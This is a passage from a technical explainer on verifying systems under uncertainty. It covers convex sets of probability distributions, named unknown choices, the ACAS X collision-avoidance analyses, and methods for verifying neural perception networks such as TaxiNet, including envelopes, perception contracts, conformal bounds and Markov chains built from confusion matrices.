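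A cleverer rule might avoid the problem. In category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how structures combine, a distributive law is a general rule for swapping two layers of structure. The rule required here would turn "toss a coin, then choose from a set" into a set of distributions. It would have to work in the same way whatever we call the outcomes, and give the expected answer when there is no real randomness or nothing to choose. Varacca and Winskel proved that no such rule exists. The idea of the proof, which they credit to Gordon Plotkin, is short:

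1. Toss a fair coin. After heads, choose a or b, and after tails, choose c or d. Suppose the rule turns this into a set R of distributions.
2. Rename c to a and d to b. Both sides of the coin now offer the same choice, so the coin is irrelevant and the rule must give only "certainly a" and "certainly b". The distributions in R can therefore mix a only with c, and b only with d.
3. Go back to the original names, and rename c to b and d to a. By the same reasoning, the distributions in R can mix a only with d, and b only with c. Together with step 2, this rules out any mixing, so each distribution in R makes one outcome certain.
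4. Go back again, and rename b to a and d to c. Heads now always gives a, and tails always gives c. Nothing is left to choose, so the rule must give a and c probability 1/2 each. But renaming can't turn a certain outcome into an even chance, so the rule can't exist.

*Don't Try This at Home* (2018) confirms the result and also rules out a law in the opposite direction, from sets of distributions to distributions over sets. The difficulty comes from two properties that an unknown choice shares with a fair coin toss. The order of the two options doesn't matter, and choosing between identical options has no effect.

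The standard fix is to make the sets convex, as credal sets usually are. An unknown choice between a and b then also allows mixtures, such as a with probability 0.3 and b with probability 0.7, so step 2 of the proof no longer works. In the example with three commands, both groupings now allow X to end as 1 with any probability from 0 to 1. Tix and Mislove developed this approach independently. Varacca and Winskel proved that, for a small programming language, it gives exactly the distributions that schedulers can produce if they may choose at random. Adding the mixtures does not change the minimum or maximum probability of any event.

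Varacca and Winskel keep ordinary sets and change the account of probability instead. They drop the law that tossing a coin between two identical outcomes has no effect, and keep a record of which toss led to which outcome. A scheduler that makes no random choices can then still react to the result of a coin toss after the program has overwritten it. However, the resulting objects no longer obey all the usual laws of probability.

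Later researchers found a general explanation for the success of convex sets. Weak distributive laws drop one requirement of a distributive law, and *Convexity via Weak Distributive Laws* (2021) uses them to derive convex sets from ordinary sets. *Weak Distributive Laws between Monads of Continuous Valuations and of Non-Deterministic Choice* (2024) extends the method to many other combinations, including some for continuous quantities.

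### Naming the unknown choices

With convex sets, how programs are grouped does not matter, but the order of independent parts still does. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, illustrate this with a fair coin and three colours. After heads, an unknown choice gives red or green, and after tails, an unknown choice gives red or blue.

Suppose both sides of the coin use the same unknown choice, made before the toss. If the choice is red, the result is certainly red. Otherwise, the result is green or blue with probability 1/2 each. In both cases, green and blue have the same probability. Now suppose each side has its own unknown choice. The result can then also be red or green with probability 1/2 each and never blue, which is impossible with a shared choice.

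The guessing game has the same structure. A player who can't see the coin must make the same guess whichever side lands up, and is right half the time. If the player can see the coin, the guess can depend on the side, so the player can be right always or never. Convex sets do not record whether two choices are the same, so a model that places the choice after the toss implicitly lets the player see the coin.

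Liell-Cock and Staton also show what happens if we insist on all the natural laws without recording this. Let A ⊓ B be an unknown choice between A and B, and A ⊕ B a fair coin toss between them. Then

A ⊓ B = (A ⊓ B) ⊕ (A ⊓ B) = (A ⊓ B) ⊕ (B ⊓ A) = (A ⊕ B) ⊓ (B ⊕ A) = A ⊕ B.

The first step adds a coin toss between two identical programs, which should change nothing. The second reverses the options of one unknown choice. The third makes the choice before the toss instead of after it. Both options are then the same fair toss, so the last step removes the choice. Each step looks harmless, but together they turn an unknown choice into a fair coin toss. This brings back the principle of indifference and its problems.

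Liell-Cock and Staton give every unknown choice a name. Choices with the same name always have the same answer, and choices with different names are independent. The derivation above then fails, because reversing the options on one side of the coin also reverses what the shared answer means there. The two sides no longer agree, so we can't merge them into one choice made before the toss. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that this method never gives wider bounds than combining convex sets step by step, and sometimes gives narrower ones. They also prove that the method can't treat more programs as equal without losing either the laws or the link to convex sets.

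The 2024 account does not cover loops with an unlimited number of unknown choices, so it can handle a sender that gives up after three losses but not one that retries forever. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* turns the account into a working programming language. The compiler rejects a program if two steps in sequence use the same name for a choice, and the programmer has to rename one of them. Computing exact bounds for a program with k named choices takes 2ᵏ separate calculations, so the language also offers a faster method whose bounds are always valid but may be wider than the exact ones.

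### Two analyses of a collision-avoidance system

ACAS X advises pilots on how to avoid other aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to replace an earlier system, TCAS. It gives advice only about vertical speed, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

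The designers computed this advice from an MDP whose actions are the possible pieces of advice and whose probabilities describe how the aircraft may move. A near-collision carries a large penalty, and each piece of advice carries a small one, because pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often. The designers used dynamic programming, the method behind value iteration, to calculate a score for each action in each state, and stored the scores in a table. In flight, ACAS X looks up the current state and picks the action with the best score, while also applying some rules of thumb.

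In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) used probabilistic model checking to calculate the probabilities of several undesirable events in an MDP based on the system designers' own. These probabilities are only as accurate as the MDP's model of pilots and aircraft, and a new version of the system needs a new analysis.

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues built a separate model without probabilities. It is a hybrid model, which combines discrete events, such as a new piece of advice, with continuous motion. The pilot's acceleration is non-deterministic. After an instruction to climb, for example, the pilot may accelerate upwards at any rate of at least a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity until the aircraft reaches the required speed. For each piece of advice,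 the researchers worked out a safe region of positions and speeds. They used a theorem prover to prove that no near-collision occurs if the other aircraft starts in this region and the pilot follows the advice in any permitted way.

They then compared these regions with the table, which contains over 648 billion states, in about eight days on a cluster of ten computers. They found that in about 15 billion of the roughly 196 billion states where the system had not yet given any advice, the table's choice failed the safety condition although another choice would have met it.

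This number overstates the danger, because ACAS X often waits before giving disruptive advice and can correct itself later. The researchers also counted only the states where a different first choice was provably safe but they could not prove that later advice would prevent a near-collision. Between 32 and 899 million remained, depending on how quickly the pilot was assumed to react and how sharply the aircraft could accelerate. Some of these cases are spurious, because the conditions used to prove safety are stricter than necessary. The count also doesn't measure how often aircraft get into such states.

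In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and another is 600 feet above it, descending at 1,500 feet per minute. They will pass each other in 20 seconds. If both carry on, the climbing aircraft gains 660 feet and the other loses 500, so the climbing aircraft passes 560 feet above the other. But the table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off after gaining about 70 feet, and the other aircraft passes only about 30 feet above. A near-collision follows unless the system changes its advice in time. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and was already correcting it.

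Jeannin and colleagues assume in their proofs that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. Their comparison with the table also assumes perfect knowledge of both positions, and it covers only the states stored in the table, whereas the real system also interpolates between them. In *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) removed the first assumption by modelling the encounter as a game. The other aircraft may change course, and the advice has to work against every manoeuvre the model allows.

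## Is a trained network random, and can it be modelled as a set of possible outputs?

Jeannin and colleagues assumed that ACAS X knows where both aircraft are. Many newer systems estimate positions from camera images with a neural network, a function with many numerical settings, called weights, that a computer has fitted to example data. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues study one such network, TaxiNet, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). TaxiNet helps to steer aircraft on the ground. It uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its heading error in degrees.

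TaxiNet is not random. Its weights stay fixed after training, so the same picture always gives the same two numbers. Engineers still describe the errors of such networks with percentages, as if each estimate were drawn at random.

### Where the apparent randomness comes from

Some of the uncertainty about a network's output comes from what the model leaves out. A model of a taxiing aircraft usually records only its position and heading, but the camera picture also depends on the light, the weather and the skid marks on the ground. TaxiNet may give a different estimate for each picture, so one state of the model has several possible estimates. *Positive* had two successors in the countdown model for the same reason. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) models the camera image as o = g(s, e), where s is the state and e is the surroundings,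 and the network's estimate as h(o). Here h is an ordinary function, and the randomness comes only from e.

Some programs do make random choices, as language models do when they sample the next word. Perception networks normally don't.

The remaining uncertainty comes from ignorance. The network's output for an untried picture is already determined, but nobody knows what it is. An engineer can run the network on any given picture but not on all of them, because even a tiny picture of 8 × 16 pixels with 256 shades of grey has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions.

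### Two arguments for probability

Seshia and colleagues argue that a non-deterministic model of city traffic would produce too many spurious bug reports to be useful. If other drivers may do anything, an accident is possible in almost any situation, since an oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment. A real driver could do this, so the counterexample isn't strictly spurious, but it is very unlikely, and the model has no way to express that.

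They also point out that many learning algorithms come with probabilistic guarantees, so a logic for verifying learned components has to be able to express them. They still want to keep non-determinism. They suggest working out which assumptions about the environment are enough to guarantee safety, and checking during operation that these assumptions hold.

*Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) goes further and calls both learned models and the properties we want from them inherently probabilistic. One reason it gives is that the labels on the edges of a neural network are probabilities. This is wrong for ordinary networks, where the labels are weights and can be any numbers, such as 2.3 or −1.7. Even in a Bayesian neural network, where each weight has a probability distribution, the weight itself is not a probability.

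The outputs are a better candidate. A network that classifies images usually ends with a step that turns its raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers look like probabilities, but they may not match any frequency. If the raw scores for two classes are 2 and 0, the usual formula gives the first class 0.88. If we double both scores, it gives 0.98. Doubling the scores for every picture doesn't change which class the network picks, so the network is right equally often, and at most one of the two sets of numbers can match how often it is right. Engineers call scores calibrated if, for example, the network is right on 90% of the pictures it scores at 0.9. They have to check this on data. TaxiNet doesn't have such scores, since its outputs are in metres and degrees.

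Wing's other argument, which is stronger, is that verification should take the data into account, by proving that a learned model has a property for data of a specified kind. The error rate of a fixed function does depend on the data. Suppose a network fails on exactly the pictures taken facing a low sun. With the same weights, its error rate is 1% at an airport where 1% of pictures are like this, and 20% at an airport where 20% are. Wing adds that nobody wants to prove a property for *all* distributions, because a network is meant to work only on the kinds of data that the real world produces. Somebody then has to specify those kinds, and Wing acknowledges that this specification may be as hard to trust as the network.

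Neither argument rules out treating the network's output as a set of possibilities. Researchers have done this in several ways, which differ mainly in where they place the set.

### Every picture within a distance

A robustness proof considers the set of all pictures that can be made from a single picture by changing each pixel by at most a fixed amount. It shows that the network's output stays acceptable for every picture in that set.

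Consider a toy network with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, that calculates

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂), b = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y = a − b.

In the picture, x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.4. Each may change by up to 0.1, and we want to prove that y stays above 0.45. A verifier can pass ranges through the network in place of numbers:

1. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. Therefore a lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and b between 0 and 0.4.
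3. Therefore y lies between 0.4 and 1.2.

The lower bound is too low for the proof because it combines the smallest a with the largest b, and no single picture produces both. Here y equals 2x₂ and never falls below 0.6. If the verifier splits the range of x₁ at 0.6 and repeats the calculation for each piece, it gets a lower bound of 0.5 for both, which completes the proof. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the general method, called branch and bound. The verifier keeps splitting until it proves the property for every piece or finds a real counterexample. Large networks may need far more pieces than a computer can handle.

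A robustness proof covers only pictures close to the one chosen. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, object that pixel noise also misses changes that matter, such as different lighting or skid marks. For example, dusk might darken every pixel by 0.3. A proof that allows changes of 0.3 covers dusk, but also every other pattern of changes up to that size, some of which could add a false line to the runway. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, therefore bound how the picture changes under geometric transformations instead of letting each pixel change independently.

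### Every picture a generator can draw

An engineer who wants to cover all realistic pictures must first define which pictures are realistic, and nobody has a formula for "looks like a runway". Katz and colleagues used a second network to define the set. They trained a generative adversarial network, or GAN, on 10,000 simulated pictures of one 200-metre stretch of runway. In a GAN, one network generates pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from the training pictures. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that account for differences between pictures taken in the same state.

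They then connected the generator to the network that reads the pictures. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which makes it small enough to verify:

1. Divide all combinations of position and heading into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated picture could cause.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next.
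4. Mark a cell as possibly unsafe if it is off the runway or if any of its successors is possibly unsafe.

The result is an ordinary non-deterministic transition system. The two further numbers came from a distribution during the GAN's training, but the verifier uses only their range. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. If it starts at most 10 degrees off course, it is close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays close.

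The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. To see how much this leaves out, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training picture to the nearest generated one. Most distances were small but not zero, and the training pictures themselves came from a flight simulator. The generator also produced faulty pictures at the edges of its range, so the researchers cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8.

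### Every estimate within an envelope

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) avoids modelling images by replacing the camera and the network with an envelope, a set of possible estimates for each state. The controller may receive any estimate in that set. If the network's estimate always lies in the envelope, the model over-approximates the real system, so any proof that the model is safe also holds for the real system.

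Their main example is a car that has to stay in its lane. They build the envelope as follows:

1. Divide the states into cells by distance from the lane centre and by heading.
2. Run the network on at least 300 simulated pictures per cell, and fit a linear formula that predicts its typical estimate from the true value.
3. Calculate how far an estimate can be from this typical value before the controller makes a move that breaks the safety condition.
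4. Include every estimate closer than that.

The safety condition thus determines the size of the envelope, and the model is safe by construction. Hsieh and colleagues measure how often the network's estimates on test pictures fall inside the envelope, but don't try to prove that they always do. With the finest division, the share inside was over 90% in several cells and very low in others. Near the lane centre, the condition that the car's tracking error must never grow leaves almost no room for a wrong estimate, so no real network could meet it. They consider this harmless because the car is then where it should be.

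Even if 90% of estimates fall inside the envelope, a camera that takes 20 pictures a second will produce an average of two estimates a second outside it. Not all of these are dangerous, but the proof doesn't cover them. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading the percentage as a probability of safety, because they sampled the test conditions uniformly and conditions on real roads aren't uniformly distributed.

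### Perception contracts

Later work turned the envelope into a specification for the network, called a perception contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines it by two conditions. Let R be a set of safe states that the system should never leave, and let M(x) be the set of estimates that the contract allows in state x.

- *Conformance*: in every state in R and all the specified surroundings, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
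- *Correctness*: from every state in R, the controller keeps the system in R whichever estimate in M(x) it receives.

A verifier can prove correctness from the controller's code and the equations of motion, but engineers test conformance on data because nobody has a precise model of the camera and its surroundings. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the tests to find the conditions under which a contract holds. For an aircraft landing by camera, the method can identify that a low sun may make the landing unsafe.

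Miao and colleagues also use contracts while a car is driving. The car knows its estimate but not the true state, so they invert the contract to find which true states could have produced that estimate. If the estimated gap to the car ahead is 30 metres and the true gap could be from 25 to 35, the controller acts as if the gap were 25. This prevented the violation in 33 of 45 simulated scenarios where the original system had violated safety, and journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 failed because the sets they had learned from data did not always contain the true state.

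Papers that make such arguments often do not state their untested assumptions. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control and verification of physical systems. They found that these papers often left assumptions about perception vague and rarely stated those about neural networks explicitly.

### The weakest assumption

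Păsăreanu and colleagues start from the opposite end. They let the network output anything at all, and calculate which sequences of outputs the rest of the system can tolerate. In their simplest model of the taxiing aircraft, its position is left, centre or right, and its heading is straight, left or right. An estimate is therefore one of nine combinations, and the controller responds by going straight, turning left or turning right. With perfect estimates, the model has no errors. The method then has five steps:

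1. Combine the controller, the equations of motion and the safety property into one transition system, with an error state for leaving the taxiway or turning too far.
2. Work backwards from the error state, and mark every state from which the system can reach it without another estimate, since no network could prevent the error from there.
3. Hide the true positions, which a monitor can't see, and track the set of states the system could be in. This is Rabin and Scott's construction, except that the whole set counts as an error if one state in it does.
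4. Allow all sequences of estimates that the system can never receive, since they do no harm.
5. Delete the error state and everything that leads to it.

What remains is the weakest assumption. A network keeps the system safe if and only if its outputs satisfy it. For the small taxiing model it has seven states, which we can list with the effect of each command:

| State | Go straight | Turn left | Turn right |
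|---|---|---|---|
| 1. centre, heading straight | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2. left, heading left | error | error | 3 |
| 3. left, heading straight | 3 | error | 4 |
| 4. centre, heading right | 5 | 1 | error |
| 5. right, heading right | error | 6 | error |
| 6. right, heading straight | 6 | 7 | error |
| 7. centre, heading left | 2 | error | 1 |

The assumption allows many wrong estimates. In state 5, for example, the estimate "right, heading straight" is wrong, but it makes the controller turn left, which is the only safe command. A bad estimate in state 1 may send the aircraft left into state 2, but three accurate estimates then bring it back through states 3 and 4. An envelope applies to each estimate separately, so it can't express that a mistake is harmless if the next few estimates are good.

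The method also works with finer divisions. With 101 positions instead of three, the model of the controller and the aircraft has 92,709 states, and the program reduced it to an assumption with 301 states in 82 seconds.

Proving that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption is infeasible, as Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge, so they use a monitor that stops the system when an estimate violates the assumption. The monitored system is provably safe in the model, but they calculate from TaxiNet's measured error rates that the probability of a violation stopping it tends to 1 as the journey gets longer. This probability rises more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

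The small model also makes safety easier to ensure by assuming a known starting state and no wind or wheel slip, so the commands alone determine where the aircraft is. An aircraft that starts in state 1 and always goes straight is safe without a camera. If the model included random drift, the monitor would have to allow for several possible positions and would permit fewer sequences, perhaps none.

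### One wild error

All these sets have to contain the network's worst output. Suppose a car's network estimates the distance to an obstacle to within half a metre, except on one picture in a million, where the estimate is 40 metres too long. The set then has to allow an error of 40 metres, and the verifier will find a run in which this error occurs in every picture and the car brakes too late. In reality, a single bad picture at 20 pictures a second delays braking by a twentieth of a second, or 1.5 metres at 30 metres per second. If the engineer leaves the 40-metre error out of the set, the proof doesn't cover a case that occurs about once every 14 hours of driving.

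*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) replaces the worst-case bound with a statistical one. In its simplest form, conformal prediction sorts the errors measured in tests and uses one of the largest as a bound. With 99 measured errors, the next error has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest, provided it comes from the same conditions as the others. A verifier can then treat every error up to the bound as possible, as in an envelope.

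A system that runs for many steps needs a bound that holds at all of them. If we bound each of 90 steps separately and want an overall failure probability of at most 0.05, each bound may fail with probability only 0.05/90, or one in 1,800, so it must be wide enough to cover rare large errors. Geng and colleagues reduce this problem by using different bounds for different regions of the state space, because errors tend to cluster. For a simulated car that estimates its position from blurred pictures, this made the sets of reachable states about 21% smaller in total than with the best bounds that varied over time, but verification took 256 hours instead of 48. The bounds held throughout 95.2% of the test runs. The proof doesn't cover the remaining runs, which may or may not have been dangerous.

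Another option is to keep all the probabilities. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) maps each state to a probability distribution over the network's outputs, so a rare error has a low probability in the model.

### Larger proofs in 2026

Proofs over generated pictures have improved considerably. Small overestimates accumulate from step to step in these proofs, and *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces this by analysing several steps together. In one taxiing test with coarse cells, analysing two steps at a time proved safety at three seconds, which analysing one step at a time could not do. On a harder problem, where a car must brake before an obstacle, the method still left 38% of 10,000 cells undecided.

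Akinwande and colleagues decided all of the cells, using the same generator of grey pictures. They first simulated many runs from each cell to look for a crash. Where they found none, they calculated forwards which states the car could reach and, if that didn't prove the cell safe, backwards which states could lead to a crash. If there is a moment in between when the two sets don't overlap, the cell is safe. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found crashes in the other 3,464. At full braking, the car in this model needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. Most of the crashes would happen with any controller, because in nearly a third of all the cells the car starts too close and too fast to stop in time.

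They also built a better generator for colour pictures. Its extra inputs stand for physical conditions such as lighting, so an engineer can see which conditions a proof covers. It has about 29,000 weights, compared with 3.86 million in the earlier colour GAN, and its pictures are closer to those of the simulated camera. They used it to decide over 80% of the cells, and nearly all of the undecided cells had not yet been analysed. The model lets the conditions change freely at every step, so it includes runs in which the light jumps between its extremes 20 times a second.

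The number of cells that can be verified still depends heavily on the type of network. In ten hours on one graphics processor, they verified 120 cells for a convolutional network, an older type, but only 10 for the larger network that came with the benchmark. The larger network uses attention, the mechanism behind language models, and its distance estimates are more than twice as accurate. The pictures are 32 × 32 pixels and come from a driving simulator, and no proof relates the generator's pictures to those from a real camera.

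## What is gained and lost when a perception network is modelled by its error rates?

A set of possible estimates has to include even a network's rarest mistake, so a verifier must allow for that mistake at every step. In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead count how often TaxiNet, the taxiing network, makes each kind of error on labelled images. They put these rates into a Markov chain and calculate how likely the aircraft is to reach an unsafe state.

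### The control loop

TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system, estimates an aircraft's position and heading from colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. Its estimates are off by about 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees on average. The controller still uses each estimate to steer the aircraft straight ahead, left or right. The system fails if the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the centre line, which takes it off the taxiway, or points more than 35 degrees away from the line, which makes it hard to manoeuvre.

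The model divides position into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide: far left, left, centre, right and far right. It divides heading into left, straight and right, each about 23 degrees wide. The aircraft moves by the same rules as in the small taxiing model with three positions. A turn changes the heading by one band, and any move that ends with the aircraft pointing left or right also shifts its position one band to that side.

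### From counts to probabilities

The camera and the network are the hard parts to model, so Păsăreanu and colleagues replace both with tables. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures with known positions and headings and counted its answers in a confusion matrix, which shows how often the network gave each answer for each true value. This is the matrix for heading, with each count also given as a share of its row:

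| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
| left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) | 2,101 |
| right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

The shares become the probabilities in the model. For example, TaxiNet classifies a straight heading correctly with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, and misclassifies a left heading as straight with probability 91/2,101 = 0.043. The network is biased towards left headings. It recognises nearly all of them but only about half of right headings, and it classifies almost a third of straight headings as left.

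A second table does the same for position. At each step, the model draws an estimated position from one table and an estimated heading from the other, then applies the controller's rule and the rules of motion. The result is a Markov chain, which PRISM can analyse.

The two tables contain 25 + 9 = 34 numbers, and would be the same size even if TaxiNet had a billion weights. The method only requires running the network on test pictures, and developers usually compute confusion matrices anyway.

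### One loop, two verdicts

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and the model records only which of TaxiNet's errors are possible. Every entry above zero becomes an arrow without a number. A model checker then finds a failure in two moves:

1. TaxiNet reads the position correctly as centre but the heading as left. The controller turns right, so the aircraft is now in the right band and points right.
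2. TaxiNet again reads "centre, left". The controller turns right again, and the heading exceeds 35 degrees.

The verdict is that the system is unsafe, and it would be the same even if TaxiNet made each of these errors only once in a million pictures.

With the measured rates, we can calculate how likely this path is. The extended version of the paper, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), contains the model's code, which gives the two position rates. TaxiNet reads a central position correctly with probability 0.842 and misreads the right band as the centre with probability 0.339. The two readings therefore have these probabilities:

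- "centre, left" at the first step: 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256;
- "centre, left" at the second step: 0.339 × 0.107 = 0.0363.

Their product is 0.0093. The other two-move paths to an excessive heading add about 0.0005, for a total of 0.0098, or roughly one run in a hundred.

The calculation also shows where an improvement would help. If retraining halved the rate at which TaxiNet reads right headings as left, this path would become half as likely. The list of possible errors does not show this, because the path stays in the model until one of the misreadings is impossible.

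If there is no time limit, however, the numbers add little. The aircraft can reach a failure from every state of this chain, and the model has no way back from a failure. By the earlier argument about traps, the aircraft eventually fails with probability 1, whatever the exact rates are. The rates matter once we ask about a limited number of moves:

| Moves | Heading beyond 35 degrees | Off the taxiway |
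|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0098 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| 9 | 0.086 | 0.071 |

The aircraft needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway, because each move shifts it by at most one band. After nine moves, up to 16% of runs have failed in one way or the other. No airport would accept that failure rate, but it applies to a very simplified aircraft. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, a follow-up that shares several authors with the original study, advises taking such probabilities "with a grain of salt".

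### Putting a value on a guard

Păsăreanu and colleagues also used the model to evaluate a run-time guard, which decides whether to trust TaxiNet on a given picture. They extracted logical rules that describe which values inside the network tend to accompany wrong outputs. If the guard rejects a picture, the system takes another one, and after too many rejections in a row it stops or switches to a safe mode.

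Of the 11,108 pictures, 9,125 (82.1%) pass the check. With new tables that count errors only on these pictures, the probability of an excessive heading within two moves falls from 0.0098 to 0.0043. The analysis without probabilities could not show this benefit, because all the arrows remain as long as one picture behind each misreading passes the check.

In the model, each new picture passes or fails independently of the last. The probability that ten in a row fail is then 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, so the system would almost never have to stop. But if glare spoils one picture, it will probably spoil the next one too. If all ten pictures failed whenever the first did, the system would stop at 17.9% of its readings. Stopping is at least safe. An error that the guard misses is more worrying, because the guard may miss it again in the next picture.

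### How precise are the rates?

The rates come from a limited number of pictures, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals, ranges that contain the true value with a chosen level of confidence. The calculation is easy for a single rate. TaxiNet misclassified 211 of 1,972 right headings as left, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.093 to 0.121. Varying only this rate across that interval puts the probability of the two-move path between 0.008 and 0.0105.

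An interval for the whole system is much harder to calculate, because all the entries may be wrong at once. With a two-hour limit, the researchers could calculate it only up to a horizon of four steps, which is three moves of the aircraft because the model's step counter starts at 1.

These intervals assume that the test pictures are independent of one another. In their study of safety monitors, Păsăreanu and colleagues note that test pictures for such networks often come from simulations, which produce them in sequences. If the 1,972 pictures consisted of groups of 20 nearly identical ones, they would contain only about 99 independent observations, and the interval for the same entry would widen to 0.046–0.168.

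### When the same error repeats

The two-move calculation multiplied 0.256 by 0.0363, which treats errors on the two pictures as independent. The next step of a Markov chain depends only on its current state, which here contains only position and heading. In effect, the model uses a new picture at each step, chosen at random from all those with the right position and heading.

In the taxiing test of Akinwande and colleagues, the controller takes a new picture every 0.05 seconds, so an aircraft rolling at 5 metres per second travels 25 centimetres between pictures. If a skid mark caused one misreading, it is probably still visible in the next picture.

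To see how much this could matter, suppose that TaxiNet's second reading repeats the first with probability r and otherwise follows the tables. The path then has probability

0.256 × (r + (1 − r) × 0.0363).

| Probability r of a repeat | Probability of the two-move path |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0093 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 |
| 1 | 0.256 |

Even a 10% chance that an error repeats more than triples the risk. If errors always repeat, the risk is about 28 times the original figure. By comparison, varying the single entry within its confidence interval changed the risk by about 13%.

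The last row is an extreme case that conflicts with the measured rates if conditions stay fixed during a run and the test pictures represent the conditions the aircraft meets. The second misreading then occurs under only 3.63% of conditions, so the two misreadings can occur together in at most 3.63% of runs. They might never occur together if they have different causes. As with the voting sensors, the measured rates therefore don't determine the risk, which could be anything from 0 to 0.0363, although assuming independence gives 0.0093.

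There is good evidence that TaxiNet's errors share causes. The follow-up study sorts the pictures into bright and dark. When the aircraft is on the centre line with a straight heading and TaxiNet gets the position right, it misreads the heading as left in 44 of 1,038 bright pictures (4%) and 621 of 1,134 dark ones (55%). An aircraft that starts in the dark usually stays in the dark for a while, but a model with pooled rates draws the lighting afresh at every step.

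Whether errors persist depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for automated driving, gives the example of a car that misjudges the position of an oncoming car. If rain or snow interferes with the sensor, it may be reasonable to treat successive errors as independent. The errors are not independent if the other car's surface reflects badly, because it will keep doing so.

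*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) measured the effect of missed detections in simulations of one car following another. More frequent detection raised the share of runs without a collision, but only until the following car detected the other about 75% of the time. The length of the gaps between detections mattered far more. This makes sense because a detector that misses every fourth image and one that misses five seconds out of every twenty both have an error rate of 25%. The first soon detects the car again, but the second may miss it just when the following car has to brake.

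A model with sets of possible errors needs no assumption about whether errors repeat, since its runs include those where the same error occurs every time. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies this kind of worst-case reasoning to aircraft taxiing. It bounds the errors in position and heading and assumes the most harmful error within those bounds at every moment. The analysis showed that one controller reacted so strongly to its estimated distance from the centre line that, when the estimate was wrong, it over-corrected and drove the aircraft off the runway. But such a result does not give the probability of the failure, and it covers only errors within the chosen bounds.

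### Two errors in one picture

The model also draws the position and heading estimates independently, although TaxiNet estimates both from the same picture. Păsăreanu and colleagues say in a footnote that they did this to keep the model simple, and a table of combined readings would be more precise.

The follow-up study counted the combinations, and its figures show how far off the assumption can be. TaxiNet mistakenly placed the aircraft in the centre in 1,056 pictures where it was in the left band and pointing straight ahead. In 804 of these, or 76%, the network also misread the heading as left, whereas the separate tables would put this share at 30%.

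The double error probably occurs because the two situations look alike. The line appears on the right side of the picture both when the aircraft is to the left of the line and when it is on the line but points left. The controller should turn the aircraft right in both cases, so the error does no harm.

The two-move path is somewhat doubtful for the same reason. At its second step, the aircraft is to the right of the line and points right, so the line should appear well to the left in the picture. TaxiNet would output "centre, left" only if it mistook this for a picture with the line on the right. That may happen less often than the 3.63% we get from multiplying the two rates, and perhaps never.

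If a combination of errors never occurs, a counterexample that depends on it is spurious, but the non-deterministic model still over-approximates the system. The probabilistic model isn't guaranteed to err on the safe side, because multiplying the two error rates may overstate the frequency of one combination and understate that of another.

Counting combinations solves this problem but needs more data. With 15 combinations of position and heading, the table has 225 entries instead of 34. The 11,108 pictures average 49 per entry, but many entries will have few or none.

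### The width of the bands

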